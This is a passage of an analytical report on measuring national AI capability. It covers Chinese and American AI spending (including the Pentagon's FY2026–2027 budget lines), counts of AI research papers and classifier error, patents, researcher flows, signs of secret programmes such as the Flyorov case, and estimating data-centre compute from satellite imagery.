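Local subsidies are harder to count because many involve no payment. A city can offer a company cheap land, free offices, a tax reduction or discounted electricity. An analyst can search the annual reports of listed companies for government support, but these reports seldom separate support for AI from other support, and unlisted companies publish much less. If Beijing gives a province money and the province passes it to a company, adding the central and provincial budgets together counts that money twice.

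Comparisons between countries also depend on the exchange rate used. Suppose a Chinese laboratory spends 700 million yuan, and a dollar is worth, in round figures, 7 yuan on the currency market and 3.5 yuan by purchasing power, which is based on what money buys locally. The budget is $100 million at the first rate and $200 million at the second. Neither figure is right if the laboratory spends 60 percent on local salaries and 40 percent on chips at world prices. Converting the salaries by purchasing power gives $120 million and converting the chips at the market rate gives $40 million, so the budget would buy about what $160 million buys in the United States. Few published comparisons convert the parts separately, partly because outsiders seldom know how a laboratory divides its budget.

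These problems bias estimates of China's AI spending in both directions. Leaving out state money understates it, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, and so does converting salaries at the market rate. Adding up fund announcements and overlapping budgets overstates it. A single figure for Chinese state spending on AI is of little use without a range or an account of what it includes.

### The Pentagon's request for 2026

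American defence budgets are unusually open, but they do not give a total for AI. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) requested $961.6 billion for fiscal year 2026, and its summary has no separate AI total. The request includes the $13.4 billion discussed earlier, which is listed under "autonomous and remotely operated systems". An official who briefed reporters called the $13.4 billion a request for autonomy, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, but the trade press, including MeriTalk and CDO Magazine, described it as money for both AI and autonomy.

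The difference matters because a remotely operated aircraft can contain hardly any AI. Most of the money was for aerial drones and vessels. Ground vehicles received $210 million, and software meant to let all these machines work together received $1.2 billion. A separate $3.1 billion was for counter-drone defences. The only item explicitly labelled as AI in the reports, "AI and automation", received $200 million.

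Drone funding is part of ordinary weapons programmes. According to Washington Technology's *How drone warfare fares in the 2026 budget* (2025), the 2026 budget request included $305.5 million for the Navy's MQ-25, a drone that flies from aircraft carriers, and $26.7 million for the Air Force's older MQ-9. It also included $789.4 million for prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, but all but $111 million of this depended on a separate spending bill. An analyst who read only the regular budget would have missed most of the prototype funding and might have concluded that the Air Force was abandoning the aircraft.

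Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, searched the budget documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" to locate the $13.4 billion. The Department of Defense counts just over 2,000 procurement and research lines in the 2026 request, so about one in six contained at least one of these terms, while the $13.4 billion was only about 3.5 percent of the procurement and research money. Autonomy is presumably a small part of a larger project in many of those lines. The search also doesn't show how much of each line's money, if any, officials included in the $13.4 billion.

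### The request for 2027

A year later, both the labels and the amounts had changed. The Pentagon, by then calling itself the Department of War, asked for $1,450 billion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion under the heading "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control". The second part is a plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services. Elsewhere, the book describes the whole $58.5 billion as an investment "in AI".

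Under this heading the book lists $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing, $6.8 billion for putting AI into platforms and office work, $2.3 billion for two command systems, including the Maven Smart System, and $2.2 billion for research. These add up to $57.3 billion, which is $1.2 billion less than the heading's total. Under a second heading, the book lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

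Most of the new money is in a part of the request that Congress does not handle through the annual spending bills. The department asked for $1,100 billion in the ordinary way and assumed that Congress would provide another $350 billion in a later "reconciliation" bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) names drones and AI among the priorities for which the department requested this second kind of money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) gives the individual items and the budget lines that hold them:

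| Item | Amount | What it pays for | Where it is in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training | One research line, "Defense Autonomous Warfare Group" |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (the AI Arsenal) | $46.0 billion | Central, regional and portable computing centres | $29.5 billion in "Major Equipment, OSD"; $12.3 billion in an agency's running costs; $4.2 billion under its own name |
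| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified | "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" |
| Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance | "Alpha-1 Development Activities" |

The last three items total $48.9 billion, and all have "AI" in their names. A search for "artificial intelligence" in budget line titles alone would find $4.2 billion of that. A search limited to procurement and research, like Deltek's for 2025, would miss the $12.3 billion in running costs.

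The Drone Dominance budget is misleading in a different way, because all of it is in a research line. Yet $16.9 billion is for buying drones and encouraging factories to make more, $14.4 billion is for defence against drones, and $4.3 billion is for training and otherwise preparing people to use them. Only the $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" has autonomy in its name. An official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department can buy items with research money but does not typically buy a large lot of one thing that way. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described the group that would receive the money as a "pathfinder" looking for the best technology. An analyst who relied on the research label would overestimate by years how long all these drones will take to arrive.

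The headings also overlap. The $54.0 billion for autonomous systems includes $39.2 billion for Drone Dominance, and the separate $20.6 billion for countering such systems includes another $14.4 billion for it. Adding all three headings gives $128.2 billion, which counts Drone Dominance's $53.6 billion twice. The correct sum is $74.6 billion, consistent with the $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Officials speaking to DefenseScoop gave a figure of $70 billion for what sounds like the same thing. Without Drone Dominance, the heading for autonomous systems is $14.8 billion, not much more than the previous year's $13.4 billion.

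Other AI spending falls outside these headings. The department's request for munitions includes "advanced autonomous munitions systems", and its plans for the Golden Dome missile shield include a command system linking every sensor and interceptor, with further details classified. Some of the software in these systems may well use AI, but nobody can work out its cost from the published budget lines.

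### Is AI 1 percent of the defence budget?

Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher and co-author of the AI arms control paper discussed earlier, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 podcast interview that AI made up about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He took the figure from an analysis Bloomberg had made "a couple years ago" and said the defence department had no good answer of its own. He argued from the figure that AI was "not even a priority" and that the United States and China were not in an arms race, which scholars define as unusually high military spending driven by competition between two states.

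The budget lines support almost any answer from a fiftieth of 1 percent to nearly 8 percent:

| What counts as AI | Amount | Share of the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: "AI and automation" only | $0.2 billion | 0.02% |
| 2026: the same plus autonomy software | $1.4 billion | 0.15% |
| 2026: all autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |
| 2027: AI and joint command, without the AI Arsenal | $12.5 billion | 0.9% |
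| 2027: AI and joint command | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| 2027: the same plus autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 7.8% |

Scharre's estimate was reasonable at the time if drones count as AI, but much too high if only software does, although nobody can say how much AI the other programmes contained. For the 2027 request, it is too low under either of the broad definitions. The widest total may count some money twice, because the published summaries do not show whether any appears under both the AI and autonomy headings.

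Even so, the 4 percent figure should be interpreted with caution. The AI Arsenal is a multi-year investment that the department wants funded all at once. If the cost were spread over five years, for instance, it would be $9.2 billion a year, and the AI share would fall to about 1.5 percent of a budget of this size. If Congress refuses the reconciliation money, most of the increase will disappear and the AI share will return to roughly 1 percent of the remaining budget.

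The request weakens Scharre's argument about arms races, since a department that asks for $58.5 billion is treating AI as a priority. The Department of War also writes of pivoting to a unified approach "to win the AI arms race". To count as an arms race under Scharre's definition, however, the spending would also have to be a response to Chinese spending, which outsiders know even less about. The department's rhetoric does not prove this, because officials asking for money have an obvious reason to describe a race.

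The American military AI spending figures of $13.4 billion and, a year later, $58.5 billion are also not comparable, because the first is mostly for drones and the second is mostly for data centres. The 2026 summary had no heading for AI and joint command, so there is no earlier published figure to compare with that heading.

### Signs of a bad total

The quickest check is to compare the date of the evidence with the period it is supposed to cover. Bego's figure of more than $48 billion for private defence investment in 2025 comes from a report that the data firm PitchBook published in August of that year. Bego's figure of over $300 billion for infrastructure spending by large American cloud companies in 2025 comes from an October news article, and the later count for four companies was $410 billion. Both early figures have some use, but comparing either with another country's full-year figure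 would mean comparing different periods.

The figure given for one company can also exceed the total that should include it. Stanford HAI puts Google's capex for 2025 at more than $150 billion, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion in its own accounts. Half an hour with company reports is enough to catch such an error. Anyone who relies on a compilation should check its largest entries this way, because they contribute most to the total.

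Announced sums can mislead because headlines use the largest figure. The Stanford report's timeline labels the Stargate data-centre venture "$500B", while the text beside it describes plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle runs for five years from 2027. Neither sum belongs in a total for 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, a 240-fold increase, if Congress approves it.

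A sudden jump in a reported budget is also a reason to check whether existing spending has been relabelled before concluding that policy has changed. The same check is worth making when several articles repeat a figure without defining it, since they may all have copied it from one press briefing. If two analysts independently apply the same written definition and their estimates differ by more than, say, a factor of two, the definition isn't clear enough to use in a negotiation.

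### What money cannot show

Even a correct total is a poor guide to how good a country's AI is. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese ones, although private investment was 23 times as high in the United States. In May 2023 the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. China's strong performance despite lower private investment may be partly due to Chinese money that the private total leaves out. Chinese developers may also have got more from each dollar, and later developers can learn from published research without paying for the failures behind it.

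Spending also does not show whether anyone uses the AI it pays for. According to Stanford HAI, the United States ranks 24th for the share of its population that uses generative AI, at 28.3 percent. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre guessed that the American armed forces were at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and perhaps ten. If so, a lead of several months for American AI companies over Chinese ones would make little difference on the battlefield, and the outcome would depend more on which army learned to use the technology first.

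Cheap weapons can matter more than expensive ones. Scharre gives the example of Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small drone boats carrying explosives and used them to sink and damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Someone ranking the two navies by spending would have expected the opposite result.

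## Measuring research output

Scientific papers show what a country's researchers have worked out, which a spending total cannot. Authors also list their employers and often name their funders, so an analyst can sort papers by country, topic and institution. Which country ranks first can depend on how the analyst defines AI and on other choices about how to count the papers.

### How analysts count a country's AI papers

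The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free public platform launched in 2022. The platform bases its research counts on a merged collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Observatory's *Documentation* explains in detail how CSET assembles the collection and where it is incomplete.

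The records come from five sources, including OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal publishes them. About half of the articles have no abstract, and about a fifth have no listed author. New records also arrive slowly, and the Observatory warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. An apparent drop in a country's output last year may only mean that some records have not arrived yet.

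Next, software removes duplicates. The same work might appear on arXiv in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. The software strips accents, punctuation and spaces from titles and abstracts. It treats two records as one article if at least two of these match: the title, the abstract, the list of references, and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. The merged article gets the earlier year. A paper that appears in Chinese in one source and in English in another is harder to match, and it counts twice if the software misses it.

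After another program picks out the articles about AI, the analyst assigns them to countries. The Observatory credits an article to every country where at least one author's organisation is based, so a paper by two authors in the United States and one in China counts once for each country. Other analysts split the credit between the countries, which lowers the totals of those whose researchers often write with colleagues abroad.

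Stanford HAI also gives each country full credit, but it takes its papers from OpenAlex alone and could not find a country for 39.3 percent of the AI papers from 2024. China accounted for 17.8 percent and the United States for 7.3 percent, so the unassigned share is almost four times the gap between them. China probably still leads, because the American share of the unassigned papers would have to be about 27 percentage points higher than the Chinese share to close the gap. The order of India and the United States is much less certain, because only 0.3 points separate them.

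Last, the analyst may weight papers by how often others cite them. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the Observatory ranks each article only against others from the same year. The analyst can then count each country's articles in, for example, the most-cited tenth. Citations measure attention, which is not quite the same as importance, since a popular dataset or a survey of the field can collect more of them than a difficult result.

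### Teaching software to recognise an AI paper

Nobody can read 280 million articles, and searching them for keywords works badly because researchers keep changing the words they use. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) instead uses subject tags from arXiv, which authors choose when they post a paper and editors then review. The CSET team took the 1.06 million papers posted from 2010 to 2019, of which 107,380 had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics, and systems of interacting agents. It then built a classifier on SciBERT, a language model already trained on scientific text. The team trained the classifier to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether the paper had one of those six tags.

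The team tested the classifier on a tenth of the papers, which it had kept out of training. Precision, the share of flagged papers that had an AI tag, was 0.83. Recall, the share of all AI-tagged papers that the classifier flagged, was 0.85. The team's list of 100 keywords had a precision of 0.76 but a recall of only 0.43, so it missed more than half of the AI-tagged papers. A method that the publisher Elsevier had developed from 797 terms had a slightly higher recall of 0.49. Outside experts had failed to agree on a set of keywords when Elsevier asked them to.

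The keyword list worked best on papers from 2019, the year the team wrote it, and steadily worse on earlier ones. If the list missed more of the early papers, a count based on it would exaggerate how fast the field had grown. The trained classifier was also weaker on early years, mainly because its training data included fewer papers from those years.

These scores apply only to arXiv, where most papers are in physics, mathematics and computer science. Other databases have no such tags to test against, so the team compared the classifier's choices with another database's subject categories and found the choices plausible. The team did not apply the classifier to medicine, chemistry or the social sciences, because the model was trained on few papers from those fields. A hospital's paper on software that reads X-rays could therefore go uncounted.

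The Observatory now uses a newer model, trained on the same kind of tags. It covers only articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract, so it misses every paper published entirely in Chinese. Narrower topics are even harder to classify. When the Observatory built a classifier for AI safety research, two people independently labelled 256 articles and agreed on 75 percent of them. If people disagree that often, part of any error rate comes from how the topic is defined, and better software will not remove that part.

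### How missed papers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 AI papers from country A and 80,000 from country B (both countries are invented). Human checkers find that its precision is 0.85 in both. Its recall is 0.8 in country A but only 0.6 in country B, where more papers lack an English abstract. To estimate the true number, the analyst multiplies the flagged papers by precision, which removes the false ones, and divides by recall, which adds back the missed ones:

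- Country A: 100,000 × 0.85 ÷ 0.8 = 106,250
- Country B: 80,000 × 0.85 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 113,300

Country A was 20,000 papers ahead before the correction and is about 7,000 behind after it.

The new ranking depends on an accurate estimate of country B's recall. If recall were above 0.64, country A would be ahead again. Checkers can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged papers, but to estimate recall they also have to find AI papers that the software missed. They draw a random sample of all of country B's papers, pick out the ones about AI by hand, and calculate what share of those the software had flagged. Estimating a recall of 0.60 to within four percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes almost 600 AI papers. If one paper in thirty is about AI, the checkers have to go through more than 17,000 papers. That is a lot of work, and it is a good reason to distrust a ranking that applies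 one recall figure to every country.

Precision measured in one country doesn't apply to another either, even if the software works equally well in both. The software might catch 80 percent of AI papers and wrongly flag 1 percent of the others. In a country where 100 of every 1,000 papers are about AI, it would flag 80 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a precision of 0.90. If only 20 of every 1,000 were about AI, it would flag 16 correctly and about 10 wrongly, and precision would fall to 0.62.

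The Rogan–Gladen adjustment avoids this by using the false-flag rate instead. The true share is the flagged share minus the false-flag rate, all divided by recall minus the false-flag rate. For the second country, this gives (0.0258 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01) = 0.02, which is correct. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) used this adjustment to correct a detector's estimate of how many arXiv papers were written by language models.

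### Chinese and American results

The Emerging Technology Observatory's main tool for comparing countries is the Research Almanac, which gives totals by country, institution and company for each topic. Its Country Activity Tracker covers AI in particular. The underlying collection isn't public, because some of it is licensed from commercial providers, but the Observatory publishes its topic labels for the papers in OpenAlex. Anyone who doubts a count, including a rival government, can download the labels and do their own count.

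The table below sets the Emerging Technology Observatory's totals beside Stanford HAI's much more selective list of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers:

| What is counted | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers in English, 2019–2024 | 459,932 (25%) | 261,681 (14%) | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| Most-cited tenth of these papers | 59,577 (33%) | 43,026 (24%) | Emerging Technology Observatory |
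| 100 most-cited papers of 2021 | 33 | 64 | Stanford HAI |
| 100 most-cited papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |

China's lead in the number of papers is the most reliable result. The count leaves out papers that exist only in Chinese, so better data would probably widen the lead. American papers are still more likely to be influential, since about 16 percent of them are in the most-cited tenth, compared with 13 percent of Chinese papers. The United States also remained ahead in 2024 in the small group of papers cited most, but only by five papers, and the list will change as citations accumulate.

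The result for the most-cited tenth has reversed since an earlier analysis. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* reported that American authors contributed to 36 percent of top-cited articles and Chinese authors to 31 percent. Chinese research has very likely gained influence since then, as the top-100 lists also suggest, but the data changed too. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a revision that dropped a commercial database, losing about 7 percent of the publications, and added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries. Some national counts fell as a result. To measure the real change, an analyst would have to apply the new method to the earlier years.

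Computer Weekly's *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research* reports that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, credited China with 33.2 percent of highly cited papers in "advanced data analytics" from 2019 to 2023. This partly supports the Observatory's figure, which is almost the same, but the two define the field differently, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

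### Patents, people and released models

Patents show where someone expects to make money from an idea. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1 percent, according to Stanford HAI. But American AI patents account for 52 percent of citations from later patents for 2010 to 2024, and Chinese ones for 30 percent. About 44 percent of Chinese AI patents remain uncited, compared with 19 percent of American ones. Citations are an imperfect correction to patent counts, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and researchers dispute how well citations reflect technical impact. Patent law also differs between countries, so a patent may be easier to get in one than in another.

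Counting researchers who publish at major conferences is useful because expert reviewers have already rejected most submissions and the results are available within months. NeurIPS, the largest of the AI conferences that Stanford HAI follows, had about 26,400 attendees in 2025. But conferences published only 23.8 percent of AI papers in 2024, down from 36.6 percent in 2013. Author lists also give employers rather than nationalities, so a Chinese citizen working at Stanford counts toward American research strength until she takes a job in Beijing.

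Tracking researchers from one employer to the next can catch that move. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 percent from 2017 to 2025, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. For every 100 people who came in 2017, about 55 came in 2024 and 11 in 2025. A drop this sudden could reflect a change in policy or in the job market. It could also be partly an artefact, because researchers who have just moved may not yet have published anything under their new address. The figures come from Zeki, a data firm that identifies talent only outside China, so its data can't show how many AI researchers China has.

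Released models are the closest of these measures to working technology. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable models. Its printed report counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while the web version, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, possibly because Epoch AI keeps adding models to past years. The ratio between the two countries barely changed, so it is more reliable here than either total. The list counts small and enormous models equally, and it depends on what its editors notice. Companies also choose what to release, so a model that a laboratory keeps for its own use, or its government's, may never appear.

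### Finding military research in open papers

Some military research appears in ordinary journals because scientists at military academies build careers on publications much as other academics do. An analyst can search for it by author affiliation, funder and topic.

To search by affiliation, the analyst needs a list of military academies, service laboratories and arms manufacturers, with every spelling of their names in every relevant language. The list must include each sub-organisation separately, because the Emerging Technology Observatory does not link them to their parents. It treats "Google Research" and "Google Cloud" as unrelated, and would do the same with two laboratories of the same navy. The Observatory sorts organisations into education, companies, nonprofits and government, with no category for the military, so an army's university may well be listed under education.

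Searching funding data for defence ministries and their research agencies finds civilian professors with military funding. It also finds much work with no particular military use, since defence agencies such as the American DARPA have long supported basic computer science. Searching for topics such as radar target recognition or drone swarms can find authors who do not mention a military employer or sponsor. It can also pick up civilian work, since software that spots small boats in satellite images may be meant for fisheries inspectors. A paper found by two of these searches is a better candidate than one found by only one, but someone who knows the field still has to read it.

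The Research Almanac lists the Harbin Institute of Technology, with 9,137 papers, and Beihang University, with 9,020, among the ten institutions with the most AI papers worldwide from 2019 to 2024. Both belong to a group of Chinese universities, nicknamed the Seven Sons of National Defence, that have close ties to the arms industry. Together they account for at most 18,157 papers, or about 4 percent of China's total. Not all of these papers are military, because both universities also do a great deal of civilian engineering. The military share of China's AI papers could still be higher than 4 percent, since the figure leaves out the other five universities, the army's own academies and the arms companies.

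Comparing two searches can show roughly how many papers both missed. Suppose an affiliation search finds 600 military AI papers and a funder search finds 400, with 200 papers in both. The affiliation search found half of the funder search's papers. If it also found half of all military AI papers, there are 1,200 in total. The two searches together found 800, so both missed about 400. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking fish and catching them again. The method assumes that the searches are independent, which is doubtful here. Authors who disclose a military employer probably also disclose military funding, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

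These measures miss unpublished research. Procurement records can reveal some of it by showing what armed forces pay for, but the Observatory says it cannot tell how much hidden research exists or how much including it would change its results.

### Research that disappears from view

The most advanced companies now reveal less about their work. Stanford HAI credits industry with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, although industry produced more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025. These counts somewhat overstate the change. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, so the count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities.

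Developers also disclose less about the models themselves. In 2020, they released about as many notable models with open training code as without any. In 2025, they withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

Counting papers therefore gives a misleading picture of the industry. The Emerging Technology Observatory's list of the ten companies with the most AI papers from 2019 to 2024 includes State Grid, China's main electricity network operator, with 1,834. OpenAI is not on the list, although it released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation. Finding out what a company like OpenAI is working on requires other sources, such as its own reports of how much research its models now carry out.

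Outsiders have also lost access to research that Chinese scientists still publish. Many Chinese articles appear only in journals based in China. Earlier versions of the Observatory's collection covered these journals better, but the Observatory and many other organisations outside China can no longer get their data. An analyst who overlooked this could see Chinese papers on a military subject disappear from the database and conclude that Beijing had classified the work, when the papers were still available in China.

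### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

An alarming conclusion drawn from missing papers is sometimes right. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms can split without an outside trigger. After Germany invaded, most Soviet physicists moved to war work and nuclear research stopped. Flyorov joined the air force but kept trying to get the research restarted. The New York Review of Books, drawing on the historian David Holloway's work, recounts that he noticed American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

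He was right about the Americans, but his letter may have mattered less than the story suggests. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw it. Moscow also had better evidence. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* describes a series of reports in 1941, before Flyorov wrote, that the British and Americans were doing atomic research. The reports reached Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, who suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. He lost some of his doubts only after spies in Britain sent more material.

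Flyorov's inference was strong because he knew how much was normally published on fission. It had been an exciting subject with a steady flow of papers, and other areas of physics continued to make progress after those papers largely stopped. A drop that affects one subject much more than its neighbours is hard to attribute to war work. That was the obvious innocent explanation, since war work had emptied Soviet nuclear laboratories without any secret bomb project.

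Flyorov could not tell from the lack of publications how far a project had got. By some accounts, he noticed that German physicists had also stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Germany did have an atomic project, but Soviet scientists who inspected it in 1945 found that it had not advanced very far.

If papers in a branch of AI stop appearing, that is evidence of a secret programme to the extent that it is more likely with such a programme than without one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme in that branch. If it does, the chance that papers stop appearing is 90 percent. If it doesn't, the analyst puts the chance at 30 percent, since the cause could be lost database access, commercial secrecy or a shift in research interests. When papers do stop appearing, the probability of a secret programme rises only to 25 percent. If the analyst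 can rule out most of the other explanations and lower the 30 percent to 2, the probability rises to 83 percent.

Before attributing missing papers to secrecy, an analyst can check whether the same journals' papers on unrelated subjects, such as ceramics, have also disappeared, which would point to lost access. The analyst can also wait until the database has caught up, which can take two years for the Observatory's collection, and rerun the old classifier to make sure the topic hasn't just been renamed. After that, the best evidence is probably what happens to the authors. If thirty specialists in one subject stop publishing within a few months while colleagues in related subjects continue, and several of the specialists join a new institute with no public website, secrecy becomes the more likely explanation. If they join an AI company, the motive may be purely commercial.

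A state that knows about Flyorov can also keep publishing a few harmless papers under the names of researchers whose silence would be noticed. Continued publication is therefore weak evidence that there is no secret programme.

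## Measuring computing power

Compute is easier to count than research, talent or military use. A state can stop its scientists from publishing, but training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and as much electricity as a town uses. A handful of companies, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, design most of the leading AI chips outside China, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

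Analysts can estimate how many chips companies have sold, or look for the data centres where the chips run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours following the chips, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and developers can train one model across many smaller sites. But sales figures don't show where the chips ended up, so trackers need to look for data centres too.

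### Estimating sales and ownership

Chip makers publish their revenue but seldom say how many chips they sold, so analysts divide the revenue by an estimated average price. If a company earned $50 billion from AI chips in a quarter and the average price was $40,000, it sold 1.25 million chips. If large customers negotiated the average down to $32,000, it sold almost 1.6 million.

Chip counts can also mislead, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would match their speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. By this measure, the first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, equal about 278,000 H100s.

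Epoch AI keeps separate databases of chip sales, chip owners and data centres, and uses the ownership data to infer which chips a data centre probably contains. For example, if Microsoft opened a site by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes the site holds Nvidia's B200 chips, allowing three months between sale and use.

The databases partly depend on each other. Epoch AI worked out chip ownership for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Elon Musk's AI company, by studying the company's data centres. It does not use that result in its data-centre estimates, but a reader could still mistake agreement between the two databases for independent confirmation.

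### Finding and sizing a data centre

Epoch AI's analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

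Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove, so analysts can estimate how much power a data centre can use from the number and size of its cooling fans. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof, but counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A formula they had fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

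Epoch AI uses a site's cooling capacity to estimate its IT power, the electricity available to the computers and the equipment that connects them. The site's total power also includes cooling and lighting. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power if a large cloud company runs the site, and 1.4 times otherwise. An analyst who mistook total power for IT power would overestimate the number of chips by 20 to 40 percent.

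Permits can show what a company plans to build. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the capacity of each generator. Some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they use at peak, so an estimate based only on generator capacity can be much too low. Companies also don't always follow the rules. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found xAI running gas turbines in violation of federal law.

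Grid documents can be equally incomplete. The data firm Cleanview found a May 2025 utility document showing that Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, was receiving 150 MW from the grid, with another 150 MW requested. A year later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* put the site's IT power alone at 340 MW.

Company statements need checking too. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, or 1,000 MW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed cooling for only 350 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 490 MW in early April and 946 MW by mid-June. With cooling included, the site's total power would have passed one gigawatt between those dates, so Musk's claim was several months early. A filing to investors is usually more reliable than a social media post because a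 company can face legal penalties for misstatements in the filing.

### Coverage and error

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a database of 13 American sites that together held about 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. A few days later, it estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

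If the listed sites get a typical amount of compute from each watt, the world has about 34 gigawatts of AI capacity, but the total could be anywhere from 20 to 52 gigawatts. A secret programme with 5 percent of the world's compute would not stand out in an estimate this uncertain.

The missing sites probably also differ from the listed ones. Most of the database is American, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad for better balance. Some local governments do not put permits online, and sites below 100 MW attract less attention but could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. A state that wanted to hide a site could copy this design, though Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

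Epoch AI says that 80 percent of its IT power estimates for the sites it has found should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 100 MW therefore means roughly 71 to 140 MW, and one site in five may fall outside that range. Compared with other evidence, the cooling model's results were 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. The model may be less accurate at new sites, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference cases.

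Larger errors can come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Analysts can quickly catch such a mistake by comparing power with floor area.

Another check is to estimate the same quantity from several sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI calculates a site's total capital cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost figures are not further evidence of a site's power.

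Other analysts may find it hard to repeat Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its calculations but not detailed instructions for analysing the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres by satellite, but only paying customers can see its model.

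### From 946 megawatts to a training run

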